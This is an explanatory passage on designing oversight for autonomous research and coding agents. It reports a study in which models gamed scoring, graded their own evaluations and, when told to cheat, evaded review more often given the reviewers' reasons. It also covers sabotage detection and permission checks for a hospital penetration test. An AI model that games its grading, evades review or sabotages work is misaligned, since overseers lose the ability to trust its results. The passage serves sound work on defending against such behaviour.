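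*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why control of the grading matters. The study gave 17 models 38 tasks without asking them to cheat. The models exploited the scoring in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on narrow coding tasks. One task involved certifying a model, and every model that ran that task built its own evaluation and graded itself. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the measurements outside the agent's control and recomputing results independently.

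The grader's feedback needs limits too. In another of their experiments, agents told to cheat without being caught had up to five attempts. They eventually evaded review in 40.5% of cases when they received the reviewers' reasons and a history of their attempts, and in 20.3% when they received only a rejection. Programmers need more than a rejection to fix honest mistakes, so the billing system's tests could report which function failed without revealing the expected values. Reading the executors' reasoning also helps, since sabotaging a large system without visibly breaking it usually takes many steps.

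A safety-sensitive request may need no isolation. Suppose a client asks for an attempted break-in to test a hospital's network defences. The executors would scan for exposed computers, write deceptive emails to staff and try stolen passwords. Each action is legitimate only if the hospital has agreed to it, so the executors should see the purpose, the written permission and its limits. The client's hopes for the result can matter too, because a stated hope that "nobody at the hospital notices" may be the clearest sign of a crime.

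The tests on code tasks showed that informed executors don't always refuse harmful work, so the overseer still has to confirm the permission with the hospital and have a reviewer follow the whole sequence. Telling executors what the client hopes for may also bias their findings. A separate executor that knows nothing about the client can check those findings against the raw scan results. This restores some of the benefit of isolation at a stage when no further harmful action depends on that executor's judgement.
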